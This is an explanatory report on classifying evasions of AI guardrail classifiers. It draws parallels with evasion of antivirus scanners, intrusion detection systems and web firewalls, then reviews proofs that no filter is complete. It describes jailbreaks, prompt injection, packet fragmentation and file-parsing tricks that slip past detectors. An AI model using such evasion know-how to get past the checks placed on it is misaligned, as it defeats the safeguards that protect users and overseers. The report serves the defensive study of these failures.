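# How to classify successful evasion of guardrail and detection models

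## What guardrails do and what it means to evade one

A guardrail is a classifier, separate from the main AI model, that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or planned actions and allows, flags or blocks them. Companies use guardrails in chatbots, coding assistants and other AI products to catch requests for dangerous help and attempts to hijack the system through the text it reads. An evasion is an input or output that the guardrail's owner meant it to catch, but that got through because someone designed it to.

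Evasions are common and need to be classified. Some are vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker break a stated or implied security guarantee and that the owner ought to fix. Others are expected misses, which fall within the error rate that the owner accepted and planned for. A single report is rarely enough to tell which kind an evasion is, because from outside both look like a message that the guardrail should have stopped but let through.

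### Where a guardrail sits

Guardrails are external filters that an operator can change without changing the model, according to *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a comparison of three cloud platforms by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They do a different job from alignment, the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests on its own.

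The simplest place for a guardrail is in front of the model, where an input guardrail checks the user's message and can block it before it reaches the model. An output guardrail checks the answer before the user sees it. Each checks only half of the conversation, and an answer can look harmless without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore built a guardrail for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that checks the answer alongside the question, in batches, as the model writes it (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). They also chained classifiers together. The first uses little compute and checks all traffic. It passes anything suspicious (about a tenth of the traffic in one version) to a second classifier, which uses more compute and decides whether to block it. The first classifier can be over-sensitive, since its false alarms use extra compute but do not by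 themselves turn a user away.

Agents, meaning AI systems that use tools such as email or web search, need checks in more places. A guardrail can read every tool's output before the agent acts on it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluates this arrangement. A guardrail can also check a proposed action, such as sending a file, before the agent carries it out. Agentic Software Engineering's *Guardrails*, an online guide for developers, lists an open-source Nvidia package whose functions include detecting jailbreak attempts, verifying tool integration and logging what agents do.

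An exchange can continue after a guardrail blocks a request. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when the guardrail on Claude Fable 5 blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to a less capable model.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most guardrails give a text a score, often between 0 and 1, and treat it as an attack if the score is above a threshold. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for such detectors, describes two kinds of error: a false negative, which lets an attack through, and a false positive, which blocks a user's harmless message. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guardrail flags.

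The owner picks the threshold, and lowering it blocks more attacks but also more harmless messages. Unit 42 tested the three platforms with 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 prompts that had defeated safeguards before, with every filter at its strictest setting. One platform's input filter blocked 53% of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless prompts. The second platform's filter blocked 91% and 0.6%, and the third's blocked 92% and 13.1%. The third blocked two more attacks than the second, but also 125 more harmless prompts. The tests predate March 2025, so they are more useful for showing this trade-off than for ranking today's products.

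Some detectors are useless because they give every input the same result. In *LongPIBench* (2026), which tests detection in long documents, two of nine detectors flagged every input in all four tasks, and two others flagged nothing.

Where a miss could do serious harm, an owner may choose to block many harmless requests. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably benign, and calls this zone the safety margin. It also accepted many false positives for biology in Fable 5, reasoning that misuse could be catastrophic. Setting a threshold is a policy decision about which error to prefer, and two competent owners can choose different thresholds for the same classifier.

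### Why a threshold always leaves misses

Suppose 1,000,000 messages reach a guardrail and 100 of them are attacks. The guardrail catches 99% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 99 attacks and misses one, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Of the roughly 10,100 messages it flags, just under 1% are attacks.

The owner of a popular product can't tolerate 9,999 wrongly blocked messages per million for long, so they raise the threshold. This reduces both false alarms and the number of attacks caught. The first row below is the case just described, and the other two use invented but plausible figures to show the effect of raising the threshold.

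| Threshold | Attacks caught | False positive rate | False alarms | Attacks missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 of 100 | 1% | 9,999 | 1 | 1% |
| Middle | 90 of 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 8% |
| High | 70 of 100 | 0.01% | 100 | 30 | 41% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the same arithmetic to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could falsely flag no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. If it falsely flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson worried that human operators would learn to ignore alarms that are usually wrong.

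When a guardrail blocks messages automatically, its false alarms inconvenience users instead of tiring an operator, so owners tend to start from the number of refusals they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their systems so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of messages in Anthropic's real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Once an owner has fixed the refusal rate, the detection rate depends on how well the classifier performs at that threshold.

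Guardrails on agents need a lower false positive rate, because one task involves many checks. If a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of tool outputs and a task produces 20 outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰), assuming independent errors. *Passing the Test You Trained On* therefore compares detectors by how many attacks they catch at a 1% false positive rate, and also counts the tasks in which at least one output triggered an alarm.

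Choosing a better threshold did not remove the problem for three detectors that Shire and Kim trained themselves. They tried every setting from 0 to 1, and none gave both a false positive rate of 10% or less on harmless prompts about security topics and an F1 score of at least 0.95. F1 combines how many attacks a detector catches with how many of its alarms are real. The best detector still blocked about 23% of those harmless prompts, and most of its false alarms scored above 0.9, well within the range where real attacks score. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to provoke false alarms, so the 23% is a poor guide to ordinary traffic. The result does show that harmless and hostile texts can overlap in score, and while they do, only a threshold that blocks everything is certain to stop every attack.

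### Evasion, jailbreak and prompt injection

Whether an attack evades a guardrail depends only on how the guardrail classifies it. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful once the detector labels it benign, whatever the model does next. When attacks got past the input filters of two of Unit 42's platforms, the model frequently refused anyway. An evasion can also let through something harmless. If a request that gets past Anthropic's filter falls within its safety margin, the person who sent it has evaded the guardrail but may have gained very little.

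Most reports describe one of two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user prompts an AI system in a way that gets it to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in an email, a web page or a document, and the AI system follows that text as if the user had written it. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection, so a guardrail that misses one of these attacks has failed either to restrain the user or to protect them from someone who may be after their files or money.

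Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", complained that people keep using the term when they mean jailbreaking. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, depend on how developers build the application. Prompt injection requires a trusted prompt from the developer to be joined to untrusted text from somewhere else, while jailbreaking does not. Shire and Kim use the term "prompt injection" more broadly, to include hostile text that the user types in directly. For sorting reports, it is more useful to ask whose security the evasion put at risk.

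### Vulnerability or expected miss

The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities and gives each entry an identifier, has the nearest thing to an official definition of a vulnerability. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. They also define it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Behaviour without any security impact should not count.

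The second half matters most for guardrails. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* cites an older wording from the same programme, in which a vulnerability is "a weakness in the computational logic" and the remedy typically involves changing the code. That wording fits a guardrail's miss badly, because there may be no faulty line of code, only a text that fell on the wrong side of a boundary the classifier learned from examples. Under the newer wording, it is enough that a policy was violated, even an unwritten one.

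Under the same rules, the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" should normally not count as a vulnerability, which is close to the idea of an expected miss. Examples of exceptions are a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and a specific vulnerability in its implementation. The wording fits both AI guardrails and antivirus software, whose makers faced this question long ago. It doesn't specify how bad a detector must be before it counts as ineffective.

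Some people who handle these reports consider a control broken if an attacker can defeat it on demand. The 99% in the calculation above applies to a fixed sample of attacks, but attackers try variants until one passes. If each variant had an independent 1% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 100 would pass is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The attacker can then reuse the successful text, because an ordinary classifier gives the same text the same score every time. The miss rate for that attacker, with that text, is now close to 100%, although the guardrail was meant to stop determined people. Agentic Software Engineering concludes that many such filters are "inherently vulnerable by design" and that developers should not rely on them.

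The opposing view is that a detector with a known error rate is working as designed when it errs at that rate. Any threshold that ordinary users can tolerate lets some attacks through. If every miss counted as a vulnerability, every detector would have an endless supply of them, and the term would no longer help anyone decide what to fix first. Fixing a miss also differs from patching software, because retraining a classifier changes what it flags for every user. After one reported evasion of Fable 5, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. An owner who expects misses puts other safeguards behind the guardrail (defence in depth), so that one failure does not by itself cause harm. Anthropic argues similarly that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

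Both vocabularies can appear in one document. Cunningham and colleagues accept that evasions will happen, writing that no defence is perfectly robust, but they also count "high-risk vulnerabilities" in their own system. They reserve this stronger term for evasions that get dangerous information across most of a domain. An attack counts only if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the older system and two in 226,000 against its replacement.

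That seems the more workable approach, but the argument from a known error rate depends on how accurately the rate was measured. *PromptShield* (2025) tested a popular detector called PromptGuard, whose makers reported that it caught 71% of attacks with 1% false positives. On the *PromptShield* data, at the default threshold, it caught 22.8% with 2.9% false positives. A customer relying on the published figures would have attributed most of those misses to chance. The argument also fails where the owner has promised a security boundary, which is a separation that the system enforces every time, such as between two users' data.

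### What the label decides

If an evasion is classed as a vulnerability, the guardrail's owner has to act on that particular finding. If it is classed as an expected miss, the owner may just add it to a set of training examples, and customers have to rely on their other safeguards. The CVE Program requires organisations that assign CVE identifiers to publish the matching record within 72 hours of making an identifier public, but a miss has no comparable deadline. The label also affects whether the public hears of the problem, because those organisations should disclose vulnerabilities that could cause significant harm or that require action by outsiders. Companies that run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, normally pay for vulnerabilities but not for errors they already expect.

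The company whose product failed is often the first to decide whether the failure counts as a vulnerability. Many of the organisations that assign CVE identifiers are suppliers covering their own products, and when a supplier decides that a vulnerability exists, the other organisations should agree.

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. The US government then learned of a separate evasion, found by researchers at Amazon, and on 12 June 2026 it placed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The controls lasted until 30 June, although Anthropic judged from its own testing that the evasion was minor and exposed nothing that weaker models could not already do. Anthropic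 said that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

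## How evasion of antivirus, intrusion detection and web filters has been classified

Makers of antivirus software, intrusion detection systems and web filters had to classify evasions long before chatbots had guardrail classifiers. They never settled on one label for all evasions, and in practice the label depended largely on why the detector had missed the attack. Three causes matter most. In a coverage gap, the detector has no entry for the attack, usually because the attack is new. In a discrepancy, the detector interprets the data differently from the system it protects, so it checks something other than what the victim receives. In a judgement error, the detector has the right data but scores it wrongly.

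Coverage gaps have been treated as routine maintenance, while discrepancies have often received CVE identifiers. There is no settled way to treat judgement errors, which is a problem for AI guardrails because they mostly judge text.

### Coverage gaps

A traditional antivirus scanner compares each file with a database of signatures, patterns that analysts have taken from known malicious programs. It can't recognise a program that nobody has analysed yet. Once the vendor gets a sample, it writes a signature and sends it to customers, and normally nobody assigns a CVE. No vendor can know every virus in advance, and Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can identify every virus without error. A missing signature also concerns one malicious file, and the scanner's code may have no fault. Of the three causes, a missing signature best fits the CVE Program's phrase "inherently imperfect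 detection".

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, explains in its *Chrome Security FAQ* which failures of Chrome's Safe Browsing feature count as security bugs. Safe Browsing warns users who try to open a site on a list of known phishing and malware sites. If a malicious site is missing from the list, Chromium generally doesn't treat that as a security bug and asks people to report the site through a separate form. If a site is on the list and loads anyway, for example by getting past the warning page without any action from the user, Chromium does treat that as a security bug. The user reaches a malicious site in both cases, but only in the second did the browser fail to act correctly on the information it had.

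The Chromium project applies the same reasoning to its list of sensitive files and folders that websites may not open. It describes the list as defence in depth and does not count a gap in it as a security bug, especially since the user has to select the file first. The project does, however, want reports from anyone who can clearly demonstrate a way around its download protections, or who finds a new file type that can compromise a user who never opens the file. A missing entry can therefore still merit a report if the omitted item is dangerous enough.

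### Discrepancies in intrusion detection

A network intrusion detection system watches copies of the traffic on a network and raises an alarm when it finds a known attack. It has to predict what the receiving computer will do with each packet (a small unit of network data). The computer might discard a damaged packet that the detector accepts, or assemble the packets in a different order. The detector and the computer then end up with different messages, and only the computer's version can do harm.

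Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, tested four popular products for this problem. They chose one well-known attack on web servers and confirmed that every product detected it when it arrived normally. They then sent the same attack to a test computer in a series of unusual ways, and recorded what the computer received and whether the product raised an alarm. The test computer acted as a control, because the product should have raised an alarm if the computer received the complete attack, and should have ignored any data the computer discarded.

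The table gives results for two groups of tests. In one, the attack arrived in fragments, which the test computer reassembled correctly. In the other, it arrived in invalid packets that the computer threw away.

| Product | Fragmented attacks missed | Invalid data wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RealSecure | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| NetRanger | 6 of 6 | 1 of 2 |
| SessionWall-3 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 |
| Network Flight Recorder | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 |

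Accepting invalid data can make a detector easier to evade, because an attacker can use data that only the detector accepts to break up the pattern it is searching for. Ptacek and Newsham ran fewer tests on NetRanger because they had to use another organisation's copy. Network Flight Recorder was a network monitoring toolkit, never meant to be a finished detector. Ptacek and Newsham also warned against treating the number of failures as a score, because a single bug can cause a whole group of tests to fail. For example, most of the failures in the fragment column come from one missing function.

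Ptacek and Newsham found that a skilled attacker could get past every product they examined. They considered many of the faults minor and easy to fix. A vendor can add a check for damaged packets, for example. But several other problems had "no obvious solution". A receiving computer that has run out of memory either drops a given packet or doesn't, but a detector elsewhere on the network can't tell which. Without a second source of information about what the computer accepted, the detector may at best report that something abnormal is going on.

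The CVE catalogue includes several of these flaws, in entries dated 1999. The security company Tenable's copy of the entry on packets that arrive out of order, *CVE-1999-0598* (1999), links to Ptacek and Newsham's paper. So does GitHub's copy of the entry on data in the packets that open a connection, *GHSA-45cf-cf6g-j6mm* (2022). INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the entry on fragments, *CVE-1999-0602* (1999), with a severity of 10 out of 10. Each description records a type of flaw that "a network intrusion detection system" might have, without naming a product.

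A few years later, Steven Christey of MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains lists of software flaws, proposed calling such cases "interpretation conflicts". He observed that they often affect products that monitor other systems or sit between them. Weimer (2005), in *Re: On Interpretation Conflict Vulnerabilities*, agreed that the class deserved a name. MITRE then added it to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists kinds of flaw rather than individual flaws, as the CVE catalogue does. MITRE's *CWE-436* (2006) covers any product that handles input differently from another product and acts wrongly as a result. The entry mentions firewalls and antivirus software, and uses Ptacek and Newsham's work as an example.

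CVE trackers give different totals for CWE-436. Radical Notion's *CWE-436* counts 169 CVEs, while Exploit Intel's *CWE-436* lists 109. Both totals cover more than evasion, and Exploit Intel's list includes flaws in web servers and printer software.

### The same problem in antivirus scanners

An antivirus scanner must identify a file's type and separate the file into its parts, such as the documents inside an archive, before it can search the file properly. If the scanner does either step differently from the program that opens the file, it may search the wrong bytes.

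Jana and Shmatikov (2012), in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, looked for such differences in 36 antivirus products. They used five simple test viruses and changed only the data that describes a file's structure. They counted an evasion as successful if the scanner recognised the original file but missed the altered one, and at least one ordinary program could still process the altered file correctly. They ran the scanners with all detection methods turned on, through VirusTotal, a free service that checks a file with many products at once.

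They found 45 evasions, some by hand and some with a tool that altered files automatically. Some evasions made a product misread a file's type and others made it misread the file's structure, and every product was vulnerable to both kinds. In their table of results, the most effective evasion got past 35 of the 36 products and the least effective got past only one. Each evasion received its own candidate identifier, from CVE-2012-1419 to CVE-2012-1463, so a single identifier could cover dozens of products.

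A scanner has a coverage gap when it misses a virus because its database has no signature for it. The vendor adds the signature, and nobody requests a CVE. By contrast, the scanners Jana and Shmatikov tested already had the signatures and would have detected the viruses in an ordinary file, but missed them because they parsed the container incorrectly. All 45 ways of causing this error went into the CVE process.

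A vendor may not be able to completely fix a discrepancy that has been classified as a vulnerability. Jana and Shmatikov thought that each flaw might be easy to correct, but that file processing in these products had thousands of similar ones. Vendors can add a signature without changing the scanning code, because all signatures share a format. But they have to update a parser, the code that separates a file into its parts, by hand whenever one of the programs it imitates changes.

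The difficulty grows with the number of programs that might open a damaged file, because the scanner has to check every version of the contents that any of them could produce. It also has to reproduce their bugs. If the scanner runs on a mail server, its operators may not know which programs the recipients use. Blocking every irregular file would be simpler, but it would cause so many false alarms that the scanner would be unusable. Jana and Shmatikov cite a finding that up to 68% of Windows program files in circulation break the format's specification in some way.

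Sharing code works better where possible. Two types of evasion failed against ClamAV, an open-source scanner, because it unpacked compressed files with effectively the same code as the program that would open them, so there was no difference in how the two read a file for an attacker to exploit.

### Web firewalls and the 2022 CVEs

A web application firewall checks the requests reaching a website, and often the pages the site returns, for signs of an attack. The OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set is an open-source collection of detection rules for such firewalls. In spring 2022, Yahoo and the bug bounty company Intigriti ran a three-week programme that rewarded hackers for getting past the rule set. The project's developers had planned for about two findings a week but received far more than 100.

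*CRS version 3.3.3 and 3.2.2 covering several CVEs* (2022) separates rule bypasses from partial rule set bypasses. Most of the findings were rule bypasses, in which a rule fails to recognise a particular attack. The developers called these false negatives and worked through them by improving the rules' search patterns, without CVEs. A small number were partial rule set bypasses. In a rule set bypass, one piece of input disables the rules, and the attacker can then send another attack undetected. A partial bypass disables the rules for only part of a request, such as its main body. The developers reserved four CVE identifiers for the partial bypasses, with high or critical severity.

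Three of the four flaws were encoding discrepancies, in which the firewall couldn't decode text that the receiving system could. The fourth let an attacker retrieve a restricted page in pieces too small for the rules to match. A discrepancy is only theoretical unless the target reads the data differently from the firewall. The developers gave a related flaw a lower severity because they knew of no software that would interpret the input in the dangerous way.

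This approach sorts evasions by reach as well as by cause. A rule bypass lets one attack through, while a rule set bypass can let many through. Cunningham and colleagues also used reach to identify the most serious evasions of Anthropic's guardrail. Someone handling a report may find reach easier to establish than cause, because an outsider can try the same method with several attacks but usually can't inspect the detector.

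The developers wrote that the volume of findings had overwhelmed them and that they struggled to sort the critical bypasses from dozens of valid but less serious ones. They released the fixes on 19 September 2022, four months after the programme closed, and acknowledged that this was well beyond the industry's usual 90 days. A team that gives every miss the same priority may leave the worst ones open for months.

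The label also depended on who assigned it. Some of the flaws were in ModSecurity, the firewall software that usually runs the rules. Its maker, Trustwave, fixed them without issuing CVEs, although the rule set's developers stressed that the update was a security matter. A CVE for a firewall bypass in the affected versions, CVE-2022-48279, now appears in Exploit Intel's list of interpretation conflicts.

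### Judgement errors and Chrome's XSS Auditor

Google's browser team declined to treat bypasses of the XSS Auditor, a former Chrome filter, as security bugs. The filter was meant to stop cross-site scripting (XSS), an attack that gets a trusted website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. According to Chromium's design page, *XSS Auditor*, the filter compared what the browser had sent to a site with the scripts in the page that came back, and treated a match as a possible attack.

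The Auditor ran while the browser was processing the page, which removed one source of discrepancy. But it still relied on indirect evidence. A script could appear in both the request and the page by coincidence, and the Auditor could not distinguish this from an attack, so it blocked some harmless pages.

Chromium's policy was to log bypasses of the Auditor as functional issues, or ordinary faults in how a feature works. Its FAQ describes the Auditor as a "best-effort second line of defense" against flaws in other people's websites, which those websites were responsible for fixing. Chrome had never guaranteed to catch the attacks. Microsoft also treats defence-in-depth features differently from security boundaries in its servicing criteria, which set out which flaws it will patch.

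When Chrome's XSS Auditor first shipped in January 2010, its developers said they knew of a few ways to get around it, according to a post quoted in *Goodbye XSS Auditor* by the web security company Invicti. Some researchers still considered bypasses important. Dalvi (2012), in *WebKit XSS Auditor bypass*, rated one as high severity. The developers of WebKit, the browser engine that Chrome then shared with Apple's Safari, closed the report as one they would not fix.

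Each of these decisions is easy to defend on its own, but the bypasses added up. According to Eduardo Vela Nava, a Google engineer quoted by the security company Sophos, his team spent three months surveying every internal XSS bug that had triggered the Auditor and found a way past the filter for all of them. He also said that Google had trouble explaining to developers why they should fix a bug when the browser reported that it had stopped the attack.

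Sepez (2019) announced in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* on 15 July 2019 that Chrome would drop the Auditor. His reasons included that it had many bypasses, broke legitimate sites and leaked information between websites. Chromium disabled it on 5 August 2019 and removed it for Chrome 78. WebKit kept its version until Fulgham (2021) wrote in *Intent to Remove* that the maintenance burden far outweighed its "small (perhaps nonexistent) benefit".

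A detector may therefore not be worth running even if its owner is right that no single miss is a vulnerability. A filter that someone can bypass in every case surveyed comes close to what the CVE Program's rules call "fundamentally ineffective". To discover this, someone has to count the misses together, as Vela Nava's team did, because separate bug reports that each end in "won't fix" would not reveal it.

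Chromium treated the leaks differently from the bypasses. By watching what the Auditor blocked, an attacker could learn what was on another website's page. Browsers are supposed to keep websites from reading each other's pages, so Chromium described this as a violation of that rule and fixed most of the known leaks. Ptacek and Newsham had found a similar danger in intrusion detection systems that respond automatically. An attacker could fake an attack from an innocent address, and the system would block that address. In both cases the detector gave the attacker a new way to do harm, which is a stronger reason to call something a vulnerability than a missed attack is.

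MITRE also has an entry for judgement errors by learned systems. It covers products that use machine learning or a similar mechanism to recognise complex inputs but mishandle inputs that someone has altered to cause a wrong answer. According to GCVE's copy of the entry, *CWE-1039*, "any mistake in classification can introduce a vulnerability" when a security-critical decision depends on the classification. Taken literally, this would cover every successful evasion of an AI guardrail. The CVE Program's exclusion for imperfect detection supports the opposite conclusion.

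CVELogic's *CWE-1039* lists only three CVEs under the label, compared with 109 or 169 for interpretation conflicts. One CVE that trackers file under it concerns Windows Hello, which lets people sign in to a computer with their face or fingerprint. According to the official description, given in OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644*, an unauthorised attacker with local access could fool the recognition system. The same kind of error can reasonably get a different label in Windows Hello than in the XSS Auditor, because a login check is supposed to keep strangers out every time and the XSS Auditor was never promised to be that reliable.

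Another CVE that GCVE lists under CWE-1039 affects Snort, a mainly rule-based detection engine in Cisco products. The category is small and not limited to learned systems. Its low count mostly reflects how rarely anyone has used the label. It is not evidence that learned detectors are hard to evade, since researchers have publicly evaded products from Cylance and Proofpoint.

### Where the comparison with AI guardrails holds

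The idea of a discrepancy applies to AI guardrails with little change. A discrepancy occurs when the model receives text that the guardrail did not, or receives it in a different form because the application altered it after the check. The correct behaviour is clear, because the guardrail should check what the model will read. An investigator can test for a discrepancy by giving the guardrail the exact text that reached the model. If the guardrail flags it, the original miss was probably a discrepancy, and an engineer can repair the connection between the guardrail and the model without retraining either. This test serves the same purpose as Ptacek and Newsham's test computer.

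A company that runs both the guardrail and the model has an easier task than an antivirus vendor, because it knows which system will read the text and can send the same input to both. A vendor that sells one guardrail to many customers faces a problem more like the one Jana and Shmatikov studied in antivirus scanners, because each customer's application may prepare text differently.

The comparison is less clear when the guardrail receives every character but interprets the text less well than the model does. This may happen with a rare language, for example, because a guardrail is often a smaller model. It makes more sense to treat such a case as a judgement error, because language has no file specification that an engineer can consult and the usual remedy is more training. "Discrepancy" can then be kept for cases in which someone could have stated the correct reading in advance. MITRE's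 broad wording could still count the case as an interpretation conflict, since two products handle the same input differently.

The idea of a coverage gap applies only partly to guardrail models. Some operators keep a list of known attack texts alongside the classifier, and Chromium's Safe Browsing policy works well for that list. Under this policy, an attack that gets through points to a bug if its text is on the list, and is otherwise an expected miss. The classifier itself has no list. Its owner can check whether the training examples included attacks of that kind, but the classifier may miss an attack that resembles its examples and catch one that doesn't. "We had not seen this before" is a weaker explanation from the owner of a learned guardrail than from an antivirus vendor, because a guardrail is trained on examples so that it can recognise new attacks.

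### Where the comparison fails

Antivirus vendors could treat a missing signature casually because adding one takes little effort. A good signature matches the new sample and almost nothing else, so customers gain protection and see no other change. Vendors have no reason to argue over whether the miss was a vulnerability, because they would make the same fix either way.

Retraining a classifier is a much less precise fix. New examples can change how it classifies inputs unrelated to the reported attack. It may raise more false alarms, as Anthropic saw with Fable 5, or miss attacks it used to catch, so the owner has to repeat the earlier tests as well as check the new case. The owner may reasonably leave a minor evasion unfixed because the repair would cause ordinary users too much trouble, a reason that antivirus vendors seldom have.

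The difference is one of degree, because written rules also have side effects. The Core Rule Set's developers had to replace their September 2022 releases within about a day because they broke something that had worked before. Retraining also has an advantage over signatures. A signature may fail after a small change to the file, whereas a classifier trained on several versions of an attack may also catch versions it has never seen. If it does, the repair fixes more than the reported evasion.

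An evasion may also work against more than one guardrail, because developers who train on similar data or start from the same base model can end up with classifiers that make similar mistakes. Antivirus products can share weaknesses too, and one of Jana and Shmatikov's evasions got past 35 of them. Antivirus vendors and guardrail owners can share new examples equally easily, but a vendor can then add a signature with little effort, while a guardrail owner has to retrain its classifier and measure the effect on its own users. Some owners may decide that the fix isn't worth the effort, so an evasion can keep working against other guardrails after the first owner has dealt with it.

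Weaknesses shared by several products are also harder to record. The 1999 entries could describe a weakness of intrusion detection systems in general, without naming any of them. The CVE Program now defines a vulnerability as something found in a product, and an evasion that works against a dozen guardrails to different degrees does not belong to any single product.

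## What the impossibility proofs show

The best argument for treating evasion as an expected limit rests on mathematical proofs. Since the 1980s, researchers have proved that certain kinds of detector can never be free of errors. If no detector can be complete, it seems unreasonable to call any particular miss a flaw that the guardrail's owner should have prevented. This argument gained official support in June 2026, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

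How far the argument reaches depends on what each proof assumes about the detector and on exactly what it concludes.

### Cohen's proof about viruses

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed by contradiction that no detector can correctly classify every program as a virus or not a virus, where a virus is a program that infects other programs.

Suppose a perfect virus detector D exists. Someone can then write a program P that runs D on P itself. If D labels P a virus, P exits without infecting anything, and if D labels P harmless, P infects other programs. D is wrong in either case, so a perfect detector can't exist. Computer scientists call the question of whether a program is a virus undecidable, which means no program can answer it correctly for every input.

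*An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2009) describes three ways a real detector can fail. It can miss an infected file, flag a clean one or never give an answer. Cohen's proof therefore rules out a detector that makes no errors, but one with no misses is still possible, since a scanner that flags every file never misses a virus. Such a scanner would be useless, so a detector's owner who cites the proof still has to explain why they accepted its particular balance of misses and false alarms.

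The proof also relies on P being able to run the detector and act on the result. A prompt is only text, so the argument doesn't transfer directly to a guardrail that judges whether a message is harmful. It applies more naturally to a guardrail that judges code before an agent runs it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies this case, using a hypothetical gatekeeper that admits or refuses each program by reading it and needs evidence a machine can check in finite time.

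One of his examples is a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if the conjecture is true, but no one has proved or disproved it. Watching the program would catch the forbidden action if it happened, but could not show that it never will.

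Pérez-Acle proves that no set of checkable rules can admit every safe program and refuse every unsafe one. A strict checker can still refuse every unsafe program, but it will also refuse some safe ones. If each program has a time limit, the question becomes decidable, but any checker that is always right must take nearly the whole limit on some programs, so it saves little time over running them.

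### Filters that judge what an answer means

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to apply this kind of reasoning to AI filters. It begins with Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that has to decide whether code written by a chatbot is malware therefore can't always be right.

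Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that Rice's theorem doesn't technically apply to real systems, because computers have limited memory and chatbots produce answers of limited length. They therefore proved a second theorem, which covers answers of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer using any reversible transformation that the user specifies.
- If a text is forbidden, the rewritten version is also forbidden to anyone who can reverse the rewriting.
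- The filter doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse.

Suppose a policy allows some texts and forbids others. Pairing any allowed text with a forbidden one is a reversible transformation, so the allowed text could be the forbidden text in disguise, and the user might know how to recover the original. Under the second assumption, the filter must therefore block the allowed text. The same reasoning applies to every allowed text, which contradicts the premise that the policy allows some. The filter must therefore allow either nothing or everything, which means that P, the set of allowed texts, is either empty or equal to Σⁿ, the set of all texts up to length n.

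The logic works, but the second assumption makes "forbidden" very broad. A weather forecast counts as forbidden because some reader might have a key that turns it into instructions for a weapon. If that key is just a table pairing forecasts with instructions, the reader already has the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues noted that, in practice, an attacker usually doesn't know in advance which answers the filter will allow. They also noted that models may make mistakes carrying out a transformation, though they expected tools such as code interpreters to help.

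The theorem also covers only filters that check the answer without the question, a limit that matters more for current products. Glukhov and colleagues wrote that their strict result would not apply to a filter that checks the input and output together, as Anthropic's newer guardrail does. They still expected such filters to be imperfect, partly because a user could assemble something harmful from several individually harmless answers.

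The paper recommends treating filtering as a security problem instead of expecting a better classifier to solve it. It suggests access controls, which limit what untrusted users and untrusted text can reach. An owner who cites this theorem to excuse a miss should be ready to show that they also followed this advice, since the theorem is a reason to put other protections behind the filter.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

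A guardrail usually uses much less compute than the model it protects, so the model can do calculations that the guardrail can't. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) built a proof on this difference in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic method of sealing a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computing time. The best-known version asks for the value of

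r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. As far as anyone knows, a person without the primes has to square r repeatedly, t times in a row, and can't save time by using more computers. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can use a shortcut. Making a puzzle is therefore quick, but solving it is slow.

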